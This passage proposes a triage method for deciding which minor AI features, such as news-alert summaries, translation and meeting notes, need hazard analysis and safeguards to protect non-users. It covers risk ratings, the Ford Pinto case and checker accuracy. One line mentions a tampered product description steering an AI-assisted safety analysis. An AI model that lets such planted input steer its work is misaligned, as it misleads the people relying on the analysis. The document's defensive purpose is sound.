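The list of losses shows how an STPA can overlook non-users. The researchers listed six losses (creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation), based on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who developed or evaluated image generators. The artists cared about their own reputations, and the developers about their company's. One hazard was that a film-maker's video might spread false and harmful information, but none of the six losses was clearly a loss to someone the video falsely depicted.

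The 2024 study applied STPA to three systems: a warning of infection in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and the image generators. It again counted loss of reputation, but in the hospital case the reputation was the doctor's. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's views affect the result, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare their lists. They also point out that writing down the losses first lets other people see and challenge an omission. For a news summariser, the first loss listed should be one suffered by the person in the story.

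Some more recent work has the same problem. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to software that uses machine learning, gives "produces faulty information" as an example of a hazard. The matching safety requirement is that the system either does not produce faulty information or warns the user when it does. A warning might protect a user from bad advice, but a person the text falsely accuses would still depend on readers to take the warning seriously.

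None of the studies by Rismani's group measured whether products that had gone through hazard analysis later hurt fewer people. The best reason to use the methods is therefore that they make a team write down possibilities it can then test. For example, a developer can check within a day whether its model confuses warrants with arrests.

### Using AI to find the hazards

STPA takes time, and researchers have tried to speed it up with language models. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a free tool that uses language models for parts of the analysis. They tested it on engineers' and researchers' analyses of real systems and reported high accuracy. Agreement with existing analyses is a useful test, but a model could pass it and still miss whatever the original analysts missed.

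The tool can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and identifies hazards including an unlogged model call, a report emailed before its errors are resolved, and a tampered product description that steers the analysis. An honest but incomplete description could have a similar effect. If a developer tells the model only that the feature "summarises notifications for the phone's owner", the model may list only what the owner could lose.

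Other tools help teams imagine harms without a full hazard analysis. In 2023, a team including Microsoft researchers described AHA!, which combines common kinds of AI error with the groups they might affect and turns each combination into a short scenario. Crowd workers and a language model then complete the scenarios with possible harms. The researchers collected 4,113 harms for five AI systems and found that people and the model together produced more varied examples than either did alone.

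Researchers from Google and Georgia Tech presented Farsight in 2024. While someone writes a prompt for a new application, Farsight shows news reports of related incidents and suggests possible uses, the people involved and how the application might harm them. In a study, 42 participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using it. They also reported that it encouraged them to focus on end users and to think beyond immediate harms.

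More attention to end users is good, but it will not necessarily make a developer consider the people named in a message. The headline results of the two studies do not separate harms to users from harms to non-users, so they do not show how often the tools bring up non-users. A developer could measure this for its own feature by labelling each suggested harm as falling on users or non-users. If almost all of them fall on users, the developer could run the tool again and ask it to start with the people mentioned in the input text.

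### What impact-assessment templates ask about non-users

Some developers already use a standard form to consider whom a product might affect. In the template Microsoft published in 2022, the team lists the stakeholders for each intended use, along with the potential benefits and harms to each one. The team also describes how predictable failures and misuse would affect them. A team that included "people named in the messages" among the stakeholders would probably find most of the problems in the FMEA table.

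But the template doesn't guarantee that the team will include them. Under the template, a use gets closer review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A false alert could do any of these things, but nothing in the intended purpose of a news summariser suggests them, so the team would have to think about errors before it recognised the risk.

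ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard for AI impact assessments, gives guidance on assessing how a system's intended and foreseeable uses could affect individuals and societies. The guidance is voluntary, and like any template, it depends on the organisation's list of people who might be affected.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* can help teams with that list. It divides non-users into individuals, organisations, communities and society as a whole. For the alert about Cole, the non-users would include the banker, the newspaper and perhaps her bank. For a summariser that mentioned suspects' ethnicity only when they were not White, they would include whole communities. A template could also include a more direct question: who will the text be about, and what could happen to them if it is wrong?

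### Learning from other companies' incidents

Hazard analysis depends partly on imagination, but a team can also start from errors that have already happened. Public databases collect reports of AI incidents, and each report may supply a row for an FMEA. *Klay Thompson*, Incident 1183 in the AI Incident Database, covers the story in which Grok accused the basketball player of vandalism. The entry describes the error as a misreading of basketball slang, names xAI as developer and deployer, and lists Thompson, his team, basketball fans and X's users among those harmed.

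A developer should not copy such an entry into its tests unchanged, because tests that check only for basketball slang would miss phrases from other sports, such as "the footballer murdered the defence".

Like press reports, the databases are a poor guide to how often errors happen. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* analysed 499 incidents from two of them. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents and hallucination to 56. For every group of non-users, the most common cause of harm was someone using AI maliciously or without disclosing it, often to make deepfakes. Hallucination was the most common cause of harm to users.

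This may be only weak evidence that developers should worry less about false summaries. The researchers warn that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be overreported, and that both databases define an incident as a single event. A summariser that made 4,000 small, separate errors a day might never appear in either.

The entries can also contain mistakes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically. Its entry on the activist Robby Starbuck's case, *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods*, classifies the harm as reputational but lists the affected group as "General public", so a developer searching for harm to individuals might not find it. An AI-generated explanation in the entry also presents as fact the allegation that millions of users saw the false statements. The FMEA of a news summariser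 should look for this kind of error.

Even an imperfect database makes it harder for a developer to claim later, as the factory in the 1963 cyanide case could, that it did not expect an error. A company that now releases a tool that turns social media posts into headlines can find Grok's mistake in a few minutes. Rismani and colleagues make a related point about accountability, which often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. If established methods for anticipating harm exist, a company that used none of them will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

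A court would still have to decide whether a careful developer would have found the entry and recognised the same weakness in its own product. For example, a report about a medical chatbot that invented a drug dose would give the developer of a news summariser little warning about swapped names. An unconfirmed report from a single source is also weaker evidence than a pattern across several products.

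A developer that keeps a dated record of its decisions can include its database searches, the entries it found, and the tests it wrote in response. The developer should repeat the search after release, when other companies' incidents may suggest new tests.

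## Triage: deciding which capabilities need safeguards

A full hazard analysis takes several days. A company that builds AI into phones or office software may add dozens of features for minor tasks each year, so it needs quick triage to decide which ones need that analysis, which need only a few safeguards, and which it can release and monitor.

The procedure below is a proposal, put together here from the tests of negligence law and the methods of product safety. No court, regulator or standards body has adopted it, and nobody has measured whether it prevents harm. A team using it would:

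1. answer five yes-or-no questions about each feature;
2. rate the features that remain for severity, exposure and the chance of correction;
3. assign each feature to one of three tiers;
4. record the decision and the events that would reopen it.

### Five screening questions

The questions cover most of the things that move the cost of an error onto a non-user:

1. Could the output identify a person or organisation?
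2. Could it be adverse to them?
3. Will people see it without asking for it?
4. Will it appear under someone else's name?
5. Could many people see it?

If the answer to question 1 or 2 is no, the feature goes straight to the lowest tier. If both answers are yes, the team rates the feature. A yes to question 3, 4 or 5 then rules out the lowest tier, however good the ratings are.

Roughly as in negligence law, something "could" happen if a careful person would allow for the possibility in practice. The team has to consider mistakes as well as correct outputs, because an error can make harmless text harmful, as when Facebook's software translated "good morning" as "attack them".

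A test that finds no errors is not enough to justify leaving a capability without safeguards, because a sample of a few thousand outputs can miss errors that a large product makes every day. The team also needs a reason to expect the source text will rarely be about anyone's conduct, as is the case for recipes but not for news stories.

### Severity, exposure and the chance of correction

The ratings come from two safety standards. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* covers military systems and defines risk as a combination of an accident's severity and probability. The current version dates from September 2023, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. The standard rates the severity of an accident as "catastrophic" if it could kill someone, disable them totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. The rating is "critical" if the accident could, for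 example, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million.

Those anchors help engineers use the same word to mean the same thing, but they don't fit the harm from a false accusation. A teacher who loses two months' pay has lost far less than $1 million, and the standard has no category for damage to her reputation. The scale below also uses concrete anchors but changes what they describe.

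| Severity | What could happen to the person described | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing worse than surprise | An alert reports that a darts player has won a final he hasn't played yet |
| Slight | Embarrassment that one conversation would clear up | Meeting notes credit a dull suggestion to the wrong colleague |
| Serious | Loss of a job, a client, a close relationship or more than a week's income | A school suspends a teacher after a false report that she is on trial |
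| Grave | Arrest, violence, loss of a child's care or the wrong medical treatment | Police arrest a man over a mistranslated greeting |

The team should rate the worst result a careful person would allow for, because almost any kind of summarising error usually has no effect.

The other two ratings come from ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in cars. Engineers imagine a fault in a specific situation, such as headlights going out on a winding country road at night. The consultancy Kugler Maag explains that they then rate how badly someone could be hurt, how often the situation arises (exposure), and whether anyone could manage it well enough to avoid injury (controllability).

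Exposure here means how often a feature handles text in which a mistake could hurt someone, whether or not it makes one. The team can therefore estimate a summariser's exposure without knowing its rate of false and adverse claims, which is the hardest figure to measure. In the worked example of the phone summariser, 4 million summaries a day named a person. If one in 100 of those was about a crime, an illness or a quarrel, the exposure would be 40,000 summaries a day.

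Controllability usually depends on the driver, but Kugler Maag notes that it may depend on a pedestrian who could jump out of the way. The person described in a phone alert can't protect themselves, because they don't know the alert exists. The standard also assumes average drivers, not expert ones. A team rating a summariser should likewise assume an average reader, who does not open the article.

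| Rating | Exposure | Correction before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Low: a mistake could do this harm in fewer than one output a day | Likely: someone has to compare the output with its source before anyone else sees it |
| Middle | Medium: one to 1,000 outputs a day | Possible: people who know the facts will see the output and can change it |
| Worst | High: more than 1,000 outputs a day, or a single output that more than 1,000 people could see | Unlikely: nobody who sees the output is likely to notice the mistake |

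The thresholds are judgements, and a company could reasonably choose others. Exposure uses counts instead of percentages because a small percentage of a very large number can still be thousands of people. If the team has no evidence for a rating, it should use the worst one, which also gives it a reason to collect evidence.

### The three tiers

| Tier | Which features belong in it | What the developer does |
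|---|---|---|
| Release with monitoring | The answer to question 1 or 2 is no, or the harm would be slight at most and the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 are all no | Checks a sample of outputs regularly and investigates complaints |
| Release with named safeguards | Everything that fits neither of the other tiers | Writes down each safeguard, the error it should prevent and the person responsible for it |
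| Hold for full hazard analysis | Correction is unlikely, and the harm would be either grave, or serious with high exposure | Completes the analysis, adds safeguards, then rates the feature again |

A hold lasts only until the team has worked out how the feature could hurt people and has tested its safeguards. For example, if a news summariser showed the original alert for every crime story, its worst foreseeable error might be much milder, and the second rating could move it down a tier.

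If millions of people already use a feature, a hold should normally stop its next expansion, such as support for a new language, while the analysis continues. Switching the feature off makes sense if the developer already knows it is producing serious errors.

### Six capabilities

The table applies the procedure to six capabilities. Meeting notes appear twice because their tier depends on who uses them.

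| Capability | Severity | Exposure | Correction | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News-alert summaries | Grave | High | Unlikely | Hold |
| Generated trend labels | Grave | High | Unlikely | Hold |
| Headline suggestions that an editor approves | Grave | High | Likely | Named safeguards |
| Meeting notes for an office team | Serious | High | Possible | Named safeguards |
| Meeting notes for social workers' visits | Grave | Medium | Unlikely | Hold |
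| Automatic translation of posts | Grave | High | Unlikely | Hold |
| Recipe summaries | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Monitoring |

**News-alert summaries** get a yes to all five questions. The rating is grave because a false report that a private person has committed a murder or abused a child could lead someone to attack them. The publisher could correct the error, but usually learns of it only from a reader's screenshot.

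Each **generated trend label** reaches a large audience, and readers don't always correct mistakes. When X's chatbot falsely accused the basketball player Klay Thompson of vandalism, fans posted that the story was true. The developer could avoid the hold by having the model choose from a fixed list of topics, because a label like "Klay Thompson: basketball" makes no accusation.

**Headline suggestions** can contain the same false accusation as a news alert, but an editor who has the article open can reject them, so the editor is the named safeguard. An editor who has to approve 200 headlines an hour has 18 seconds for each and is probably not checking them against the articles. The developer can measure this by recording how often editors reject a suggestion, or by inserting deliberate errors, as a sheriff's office in Utah did with draft police reports. If most errors get through, the correct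 rating is "unlikely" and the feature belongs in the top tier.

**Meeting notes** for an office team can lead to someone missing a promotion, but most of the people they describe attended the meeting and will see the notes. Reasonable safeguards would be to send the notes to everyone named in them and let those people correct them. If a social worker uses the same software after visiting a family, the notes may influence a decision about who looks after a child, and the family may not see them for months. Exposure falls from high to medium because there are far fewer such visits than office meetings, but the tier rises. A company that sells one note-taking product to both customers needs two triage decisions, and its sales staff need to know that the decision for office meetings doesn't cover social work.

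Errors in **automatic translation** are rated "unlikely" to be corrected because the reader can't understand the original and the writer doesn't see the translation. A mistranslated greeting has already led to an arrest, so the developer can't treat trivial posts as safe.

**Recipe summaries** stop at the second question because, although they may name the cook, a careful person would not expect them to damage the cook's reputation. That answer would change if the feature also summarised readers' reviews, because one of them might blame the cook for food poisoning. If a summary left peanuts out of the ingredients, it could seriously hurt a dinner guest who had never seen it. The five questions would miss this danger because the summary makes no claim about the guest, so the developer also needs an ordinary product safety check.

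### What to record, and when to decide again

Under the US military standard, a project has to keep a tracking system that lists each hazard, the accidents it could cause, the initial and target levels of risk, the precautions considered and chosen, the evidence that they worked, and the formal acceptance of whatever risk remains. A triage record can be much shorter, but it should have the same parts. For the office version of the meeting notes, it might contain the following:

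- **Decision:** release with named safeguards, with the date.
- **Reasons:** the answers to the five questions and the three ratings, with a sentence on each.
- **Evidence:** the tests behind the ratings, including how many notes people checked and how many attributed a remark to the wrong person.
- **Safeguards:** everyone named in the notes receives them and can correct them. One named employee is responsible for keeping this feature working.
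- **Rejected precautions:** what the team decided against and why.
- **Signatures:** the people who accepted the remaining risk.

The Department of Defense requires a senior official to accept the risk and a "user representative" of equivalent rank to agree. When equipment goes into service, this representative comes from a command or agency chosen to speak for its users. For other events, such as tests, the representative comes from the one responsible for the people exposed to the risk. In the military, the people who use the equipment are often the ones it endangers. The people a summariser endangers are not its users, and nobody in the company speaks for them. The developer should appoint someone from outside the product team to sign for non-users, with enough seniority to refuse.

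The record should also list the events that would reopen the decision. The most obvious is a new model, which may make different mistakes. Others are a new language, a new kind of source text or customer, turning the feature on by default, a tenfold rise in use, a confirmed complaint from a non-user, and a report of a similar error in another company's product. Without this list, a decision made for offices could easily remain in force after the first social work department buys the software.

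### Why the ratings should not become a single score

Many teams prefer to give each rating a number and multiply the numbers. Engineers who use FMEA often do this, and the resulting score makes it easy to rank a long list of problems. But the numbers are ordinal, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose a company rates severity and frequency from 1 to 5, with each step a tenfold increase. Severity runs from a $10 loss to a $100,000 loss, and frequency from one error every ten days to 1,000 errors a day.

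| Feature | Severity | Frequency | Score | Real expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare false accusations | 5 ($100,000) | 1 (one every ten days) | 5 | $10,000 |
| B: common small mix-ups | 2 ($100) | 3 (ten a day) | 6 | $1,000 |

Feature B gets the higher score even though feature A does ten times as much damage. Adding the ratings would rank them correctly, but only because each step on both scales is a tenfold increase, and few real scales are so regular.

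A third rating creates more room for error. If a developer rates a news summariser 3 out of 3 each for severity and exposure, but 1 for correction because users have a report button, the ratings multiply to 9 instead of 27, so one optimistic guess cuts the apparent risk by two-thirds.

A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other. It avoids multiplying the two but can fail in a similar way. The risk analyst Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that a typical matrix can clearly and correctly rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, a matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random when severe events are rare and mild ones are common.

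Suppose a two-by-two risk matrix classes probabilities above 50% and losses above $50,000 as high. A hazard rates low if neither its probability nor its loss is high, and medium if only one is.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $35,000 | Low | $14,000 |
| B | 60% | $15,000 | Medium | $9,000 |
| C | 15% | $60,000 | Medium | $9,000 |

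The hazard with the lowest rating has the largest expected loss. Minor AI tasks are close to Cox's worst case because AI systems make many trivial mistakes and a few terrible ones when doing them.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises risk matrices but acknowledges that they remain popular because people find them simple and intuitive and can fill them in with little or no data. Triage also has to work with little data, and it relies on rules that no low score can override. If an output could be adverse to an identifiable person and many people could see it, the feature can't enter the lowest tier, even if the team thinks errors will be rare. If the harm could be grave and nobody is likely to catch it, the team has to hold the feature regardless of its exposure. The military standard's matrix has such a rule, since a catastrophic hazard never falls below "medium"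 unless the designers eliminate it.

The tiers are still categories, so Cox's criticism partly applies to them. Two features on hold may differ a thousandfold in the harm they would do, and triage can't show which is worse. It doesn't need to, because its only purpose is to set how much work each feature gets before release. To choose between particular safeguards, the developer should go back to estimated losses and costs, as in Learned Hand's formula.

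The fixed rules also give a team that wants to launch a reason to rate a grave harm as merely serious. The concrete anchors and a second person who rates the feature separately make this harder, but not impossible.

### If almost any text can name someone, is everything flagged?

Nearly every feature that handles news, messages or posts will get a yes to the first two questions, so a warning based on those answers would not help identify which features need safeguards. People who have to fill in a form for every feature also soon stop thinking about their answers.

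Many minor tasks don't need ratings, though. Summarising a dishwasher manual, translating a menu and naming the columns of a spreadsheet are unlikely to produce an adverse statement about anybody. If the answer for a task is yes, the team only has to do the ratings, which should take about an hour.

Suppose a company has 40 features and 25 of them need ratings from two people, which takes 50 hours in total. If five of those features then go on hold, and each hazard analysis takes three working days, the whole exercise takes about a month of one person's time. This is a small expense for a company with millions of users. A start-up with four employees would find it harder, but it would also have fewer features and, at first, fewer people exposed.

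The objection would be stronger if most features ended up on hold. Four of the seven capabilities in the table did, but the table deliberately includes the kinds of feature that have already hurt people. A company with most of its ordinary features on hold should check whether its anchors are too strict, because otherwise its best reviewers will spend their time on harmless features.

### What caution costs users

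A more serious objection is that caution deprives people of useful information. A summariser that avoided every story about a named person and a crime would hide news of a corrupt minister as well as false reports about a teacher. Holding back translation could leave someone unable to read a neighbour's flood warning. These losses are hard to see because there is no output for anyone to report.

Withholding summaries usually does little harm because the developer can show the original text, which takes a few seconds longer to read. But an untranslated post is useless to someone who can't read it, so withholding translations indefinitely would be a poor response to a rare error. A developer should set a date for finishing its analysis. Meanwhile, it could release the less risky parts, such as translations that readers request, since making the request at least reminds them that they are reading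 a machine's version.

Caution can also make an output worse. If a model replaces "Mayor Reed gave evidence at a fraud trial" with "Mayor Reed was involved in a fraud trial", readers may suspect Reed of fraud. The team should therefore check whether cautious outputs harm the people they are meant to protect, and record what users lose under each safeguard.

### Can a written record be used against the company?

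On 28 May 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Ford Pinto on a California freeway when it stalled and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe, disfiguring burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge required him to choose between accepting $3.5 million in punitive damages and facing a new trial.

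In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal rejected Ford's appeal. Ford had argued, among other things, that the jury should not have seen an April 1971 report. The report recommended waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit protective "flak suits" or bladders to the fuel tanks of all Ford cars, which would save $20.9 million. The protection cost $4 to $8 per car. The court considered the report highly relevant because the jury could infer from it that managers knew how to make the car safer and delayed doing so to save money. It found substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" for the probability that people would be injured.

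Another, more famous Ford document valued a death at $200,000 and compared $49.5 million in benefits with $137 million in costs, at $11 per vehicle, according to figures that Mother Jones (1977) published. It covered fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, though people often cite it as Ford's decision to let Pinto drivers burn. WardsAuto, a car industry publication, adds that the document covered American vehicles in general and that Ford wrote it for regulators.

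A lawyer could conclude from all this that a developer should write nothing down. Experiments provide some support for that view. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises two studies, with 489 and 206 participants, in which people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten deaths, or $4 million per life. Each group read a different account of how the company had decided.

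| What the company had done | Share who wanted punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the compensation a court had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the safety regulator's own figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis that the company used and explained | 76% | $1 million |

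The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that the mock jurors took its $3 million figure as a starting point and felt the penalty had to exceed it to change the company's behaviour.

These results are a warning, and MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, did not find the larger awards surprising after the controversy over Ford's analysis. But the results come from people who each decided alone after reading a short description. Real juries deliberate, but this may not help companies, because deliberation made awards larger and more variable in related experiments. Vidmar, a professor at Duke Law School, has criticised using this kind of research to argue for changes in the law.

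The company with no analysis still faced punitive damages from 85% of participants, so the figures don't show that silence is safe. In every version of the story, the company had also rejected the safer design, so the experiments measure the danger of recording a refusal. Many triage records would instead show that a developer found a risk and acted on it.

Destroying its report would not have protected Ford. Its own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could fail at 21 miles per hour, and a former executive, Harley Copp, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and the cheap fixes. A developer's test results, internal messages and former employees could likewise reveal what it knew. Without a record of its reasons, the developer would have no way to answer that evidence.

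Avoiding analysis can also lead to worse decisions. Viscusi argues that carmakers learned from cases like Ford's to stop studying such risks. General Motors (GM) told its staff to avoid the word "defect", and a 315-page report on its faulty ignition switches mentioned no safety study. A recall would have cost an estimated $100 million. Officials valued each life at $9.1 million, so preventing the 13 deaths that GM first acknowledged would have been worth $118 million. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

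The carmakers' analyses were also wrong because they valued a life at roughly what a court would order them to pay, and a developer could repeat that mistake. In a 1973 memo, General Motors used $200,000 per life and concluded that preventing every fuel fire was worth only $2.20 per new car. Using $7 million per life, Viscusi gets $77 per car, far more than the $8.59 it would have cost to move the tank. Expected payouts would be even more misleading for a summariser, because most non-users never find out about a false statement. The expected payout is therefore close to zero, and almost any safeguard would look like a waste of money. The record should use the loss to the person described, whether or not that person could sue.

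The record should also include the safeguards the developer adopted. In the experiments, the company that received the mildest treatment had explained that similar studies led it to strengthen its doors and add stability controls. The difference was modest and the groups were small, but listing the safeguards adds no work for the developer, since a complete record would include those decisions anyway.

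Viscusi proposes that courts let companies use a sound risk analysis in their defence but stop claimants from introducing it against them. A developer can't count on that protection, so it should have a lawyer review the wording of its risk analysis, without letting the lawyer remove the findings. In the European Union, data protection law probably requires the developer of a news summariser to record its risk analysis in a written impact assessment before release.

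## Safeguards that protect people who never use the product

A triage record has to name the safeguards a feature needs, and many common ones do little for non-users. Developers add disclaimers and report buttons, for example, mainly for users. The table sorts safeguards by when they act.

| When it acts | Safeguard | Main cost | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Excluding some topics or sources | Users lose some useful outputs | Both |
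| During generation | Quoting the source, and adding nothing about named people | Longer, clumsier text | Both |
| After generation | Checking each claim against the source | Computing, delay and false alarms | Both |
| At display | Labels and disclaimers | Very little | Mostly the user |
| After release | Complaints, corrections and sampling | Staff time | Mostly the non-user, but usually after an error |

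### Pronouns that Gmail would not suggest

Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that Google introduced in 2018, suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. That January, a Google research scientist typed that he was meeting an investor the following week, and the software suggested "Do you want to meet him?" The software had learned from text in which most investors were men.

About 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none was both unbiased and worth using. They then stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns. According to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, this affected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Google also blocked racial slurs and mentions of tragic events.

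Google was mainly worried about offending users, but the ban also protected the investor, who was not part of the conversation. It did not depend on anyone noticing a mistake, and when a suggestion was missing, the user only had to type for a moment longer.

Accusations are harder to exclude because no short list of words covers them. A filter for "arrested" would miss "led away in handcuffs", and each language would need its own filters. Developers can instead train a model to recognise sensitive topics, though the model will miss some, or exclude a whole type of source, as Apple did when it turned off its summaries for news apps in January 2025.

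### How Apple brought its news summaries back

Apple restored the summaries for testers on 22 July 2025, in a trial version of iOS 26, and for everyone else that September. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could now turn summaries on or off for each category of app. News summaries appear in italics with a note that Apple Intelligence wrote them. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reports that only the news and entertainment category had a warning, in red, that summarising "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Heise's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that the BBC had asked Apple not to bring the feature back.

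Some errors did recur. During testing, the feature condensed five stories into a line that ended with "smell and age intelligence". kltechs' *Is Apple Intelligence Making Up Words Now?* (2026) describes a weather summary, posted by a user in spring 2026, that forecast "imbixtent light rain". Neither summary contained an accusation. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its reviewer used to see about one wrong summary a week but could not recall any since the feature's return. A month after the public release, he had also found no reports of new controversies.

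This is encouraging, but one reviewer could easily miss the errors that matter most. In the worked example of the phone summariser, a user would see a damaging falsehood about someone only once in seven years. Apple has also explained little about what it changed, so the improvement could come from a better model, from fewer people turning the feature on, or from journalists losing interest.

Asking users to opt in protects non-users because fewer phones generate summaries that could contain false accusations. If only a fifth of users turned the feature on, the number of false accusations would fall by roughly four-fifths. The red warning mainly helps the phone's owner.

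Safeguards for news apps also don't cover private messages. Heise's *Confusing AI summaries* mentions an earlier chat summary that made a difficult hike sound like a suicide.

### Quoting the source and leaving gaps alone

A model that summarises by copying sentences can't invent new ones. In 2018, Agolo, a New York company that summarised business documents, found that its software could not always match a pronoun to the right name. In those cases the software copied several sentences from the document to give readers the context. Agolo's chief technology officer told Reuters that a longer summary was better than one with missing details.

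An accurate quotation can still mislead. "Reed took the money" may come from a prosecutor's speech, so the software also has to copy the words that show who made the claim. Quoting is less useful for phone alerts, which are often a single line already, so the phone might as well show the original.

Translation software can show more than one possible translation. According to Global News, AI experts were calling for this in 2018. If the Israeli police had seen "good morning" beside "attack them", they might have asked an Arabic speaker before making an arrest.

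When a model has to paraphrase, the developer can instruct it not to add details about a named person, such as a nationality, a motive or the next step in a criminal case. If the text says that one of two clients tested positive, the summary should not say which. These instructions are easy to add, but models don't always follow them. A developer could test them by running a set of ambiguous scenarios, like the 900 that AI Forensics used, with and without the instructions and counting the invented associations.

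### Checking each claim against the source

Developers can also use a second model to check a summary before anyone sees it. The software splits the summary into separate claims, such as "Cole is a banker" and "police have arrested Cole", and the second model judges whether the source supports each one. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that checking summaries in pieces worked significantly better than scoring them whole, because an error is often a small part of a longer passage.

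If a claim fails the check, the product can show the original text or ask the first model to try again. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes the second approach for hospital records. The model revises its summary until the checker finds no more errors or the software reaches a fixed number of attempts.

Researchers often measure these checkers by their balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates:

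balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unsupported claims caught + share of supported claims passed)

Random guessing would score 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that two open models, Qwen3-32B and the specialised checker MiniCheck-7B, each averaged about 77% across 11 test datasets. They did worse on summaries of CNN news stories, scoring 69% and 66%. In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026), a much smaller version of MiniCheck, which might fit on a phone, scored 70% and 74% on two sets of news summaries.

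Larger and newer models can do much better. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested checkers on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which human annotators had found 20 hallucinations. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task caught all 20 but flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% of the hallucinations and flagged 0.3% of the sound reviews.

The rates can illustrate the choice a developer faces, although peer reviews are very different from phone alerts. In the worked example, 4 million summaries a day name someone, and 4,000 of those are false and adverse. The last row shows one way for a checker to score 70%.

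| Checker | False and adverse summaries missed a day | Other summaries held back a day |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 100%, with 22.1% false alarms | 0 | About 883,000 |
| Catches 85%, with 0.3% false alarms | 600 | About 12,000 |
| Catches 70%, with 30% false alarms | 1,200 | About 1.2 million |

The first row is probably too optimistic. A checker that missed one error in ten would still catch all 20 errors in a sample about 12% of the time.

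The option in the second row also has a privacy drawback that isn't listed in the table. A model like Claude Opus 4.7 is too large to run on a phone, so the phone would have to send people's private messages to a server. A developer might use the server for public news alerts and a weaker checker on the phone for messages.

Checkers are also worse at catching subtle errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that, in a small sample of financial text, an automatic detector missed 1.1% of obvious inventions but 46.6% of errors in the size of a figure. A summary that reports a warrant as an arrest may be similarly hard to catch, because most of its words match the source.

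### Stricter checks for accusations

A developer can check some outputs more strictly than others. A summary such as "Patel wins baking contest" can go through a lenient check, while one that contains a damaging claim about a named person goes through a strict check, even if that means more false alarms.

In a hypothetical case, 40,000 of the 4 million summaries contain an adverse claim about the person they name, and 4,000 of those claims are false. Running the strictest checker in the table on only those 40,000 would hold back about 8,000 accurate summaries a day instead of 883,000. At about 3 cents each for the extra reading time, that would cost users $240 a day. The calculation assumes that the software recognises every adverse claim, which it won't, so the developer should set it to treat doubtful cases as adverse.

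The software has to check the output as well as the source for adverse claims, because a mistranslation can turn a greeting into a threat.

### What human reviewers can handle

The strict check would flag about 12,000 summaries a day, a third of them false and adverse. If a person needed 30 seconds to compare each one with its source, reviewing them would take 100 hours a day, the work of about a dozen full-time staff. If the same checker ran on all 4 million summaries that name someone, the company would need more than 900 reviewers. Only about one in 220 of the flagged summaries would be false and adverse, and reviewers who see so few serious errors are likely to start approving everything.

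Human review is a poor fit for phone alerts, because an alert that waits an hour for approval is no longer much use and reviewers would be reading strangers' messages. It makes more sense for the phone to show the original whenever the check fails. Human review suits trending headlines better, because each can reach a huge audience and a platform may publish only a few hundred a day, few enough for a person to read every one that accuses somebody.

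### Do labels change what readers believe?

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and 70% thought AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. But people may overstate how often they check, and someone who checks a chatbot's answer for work may not open an article after glancing at an alert. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred guidance on checking the results.

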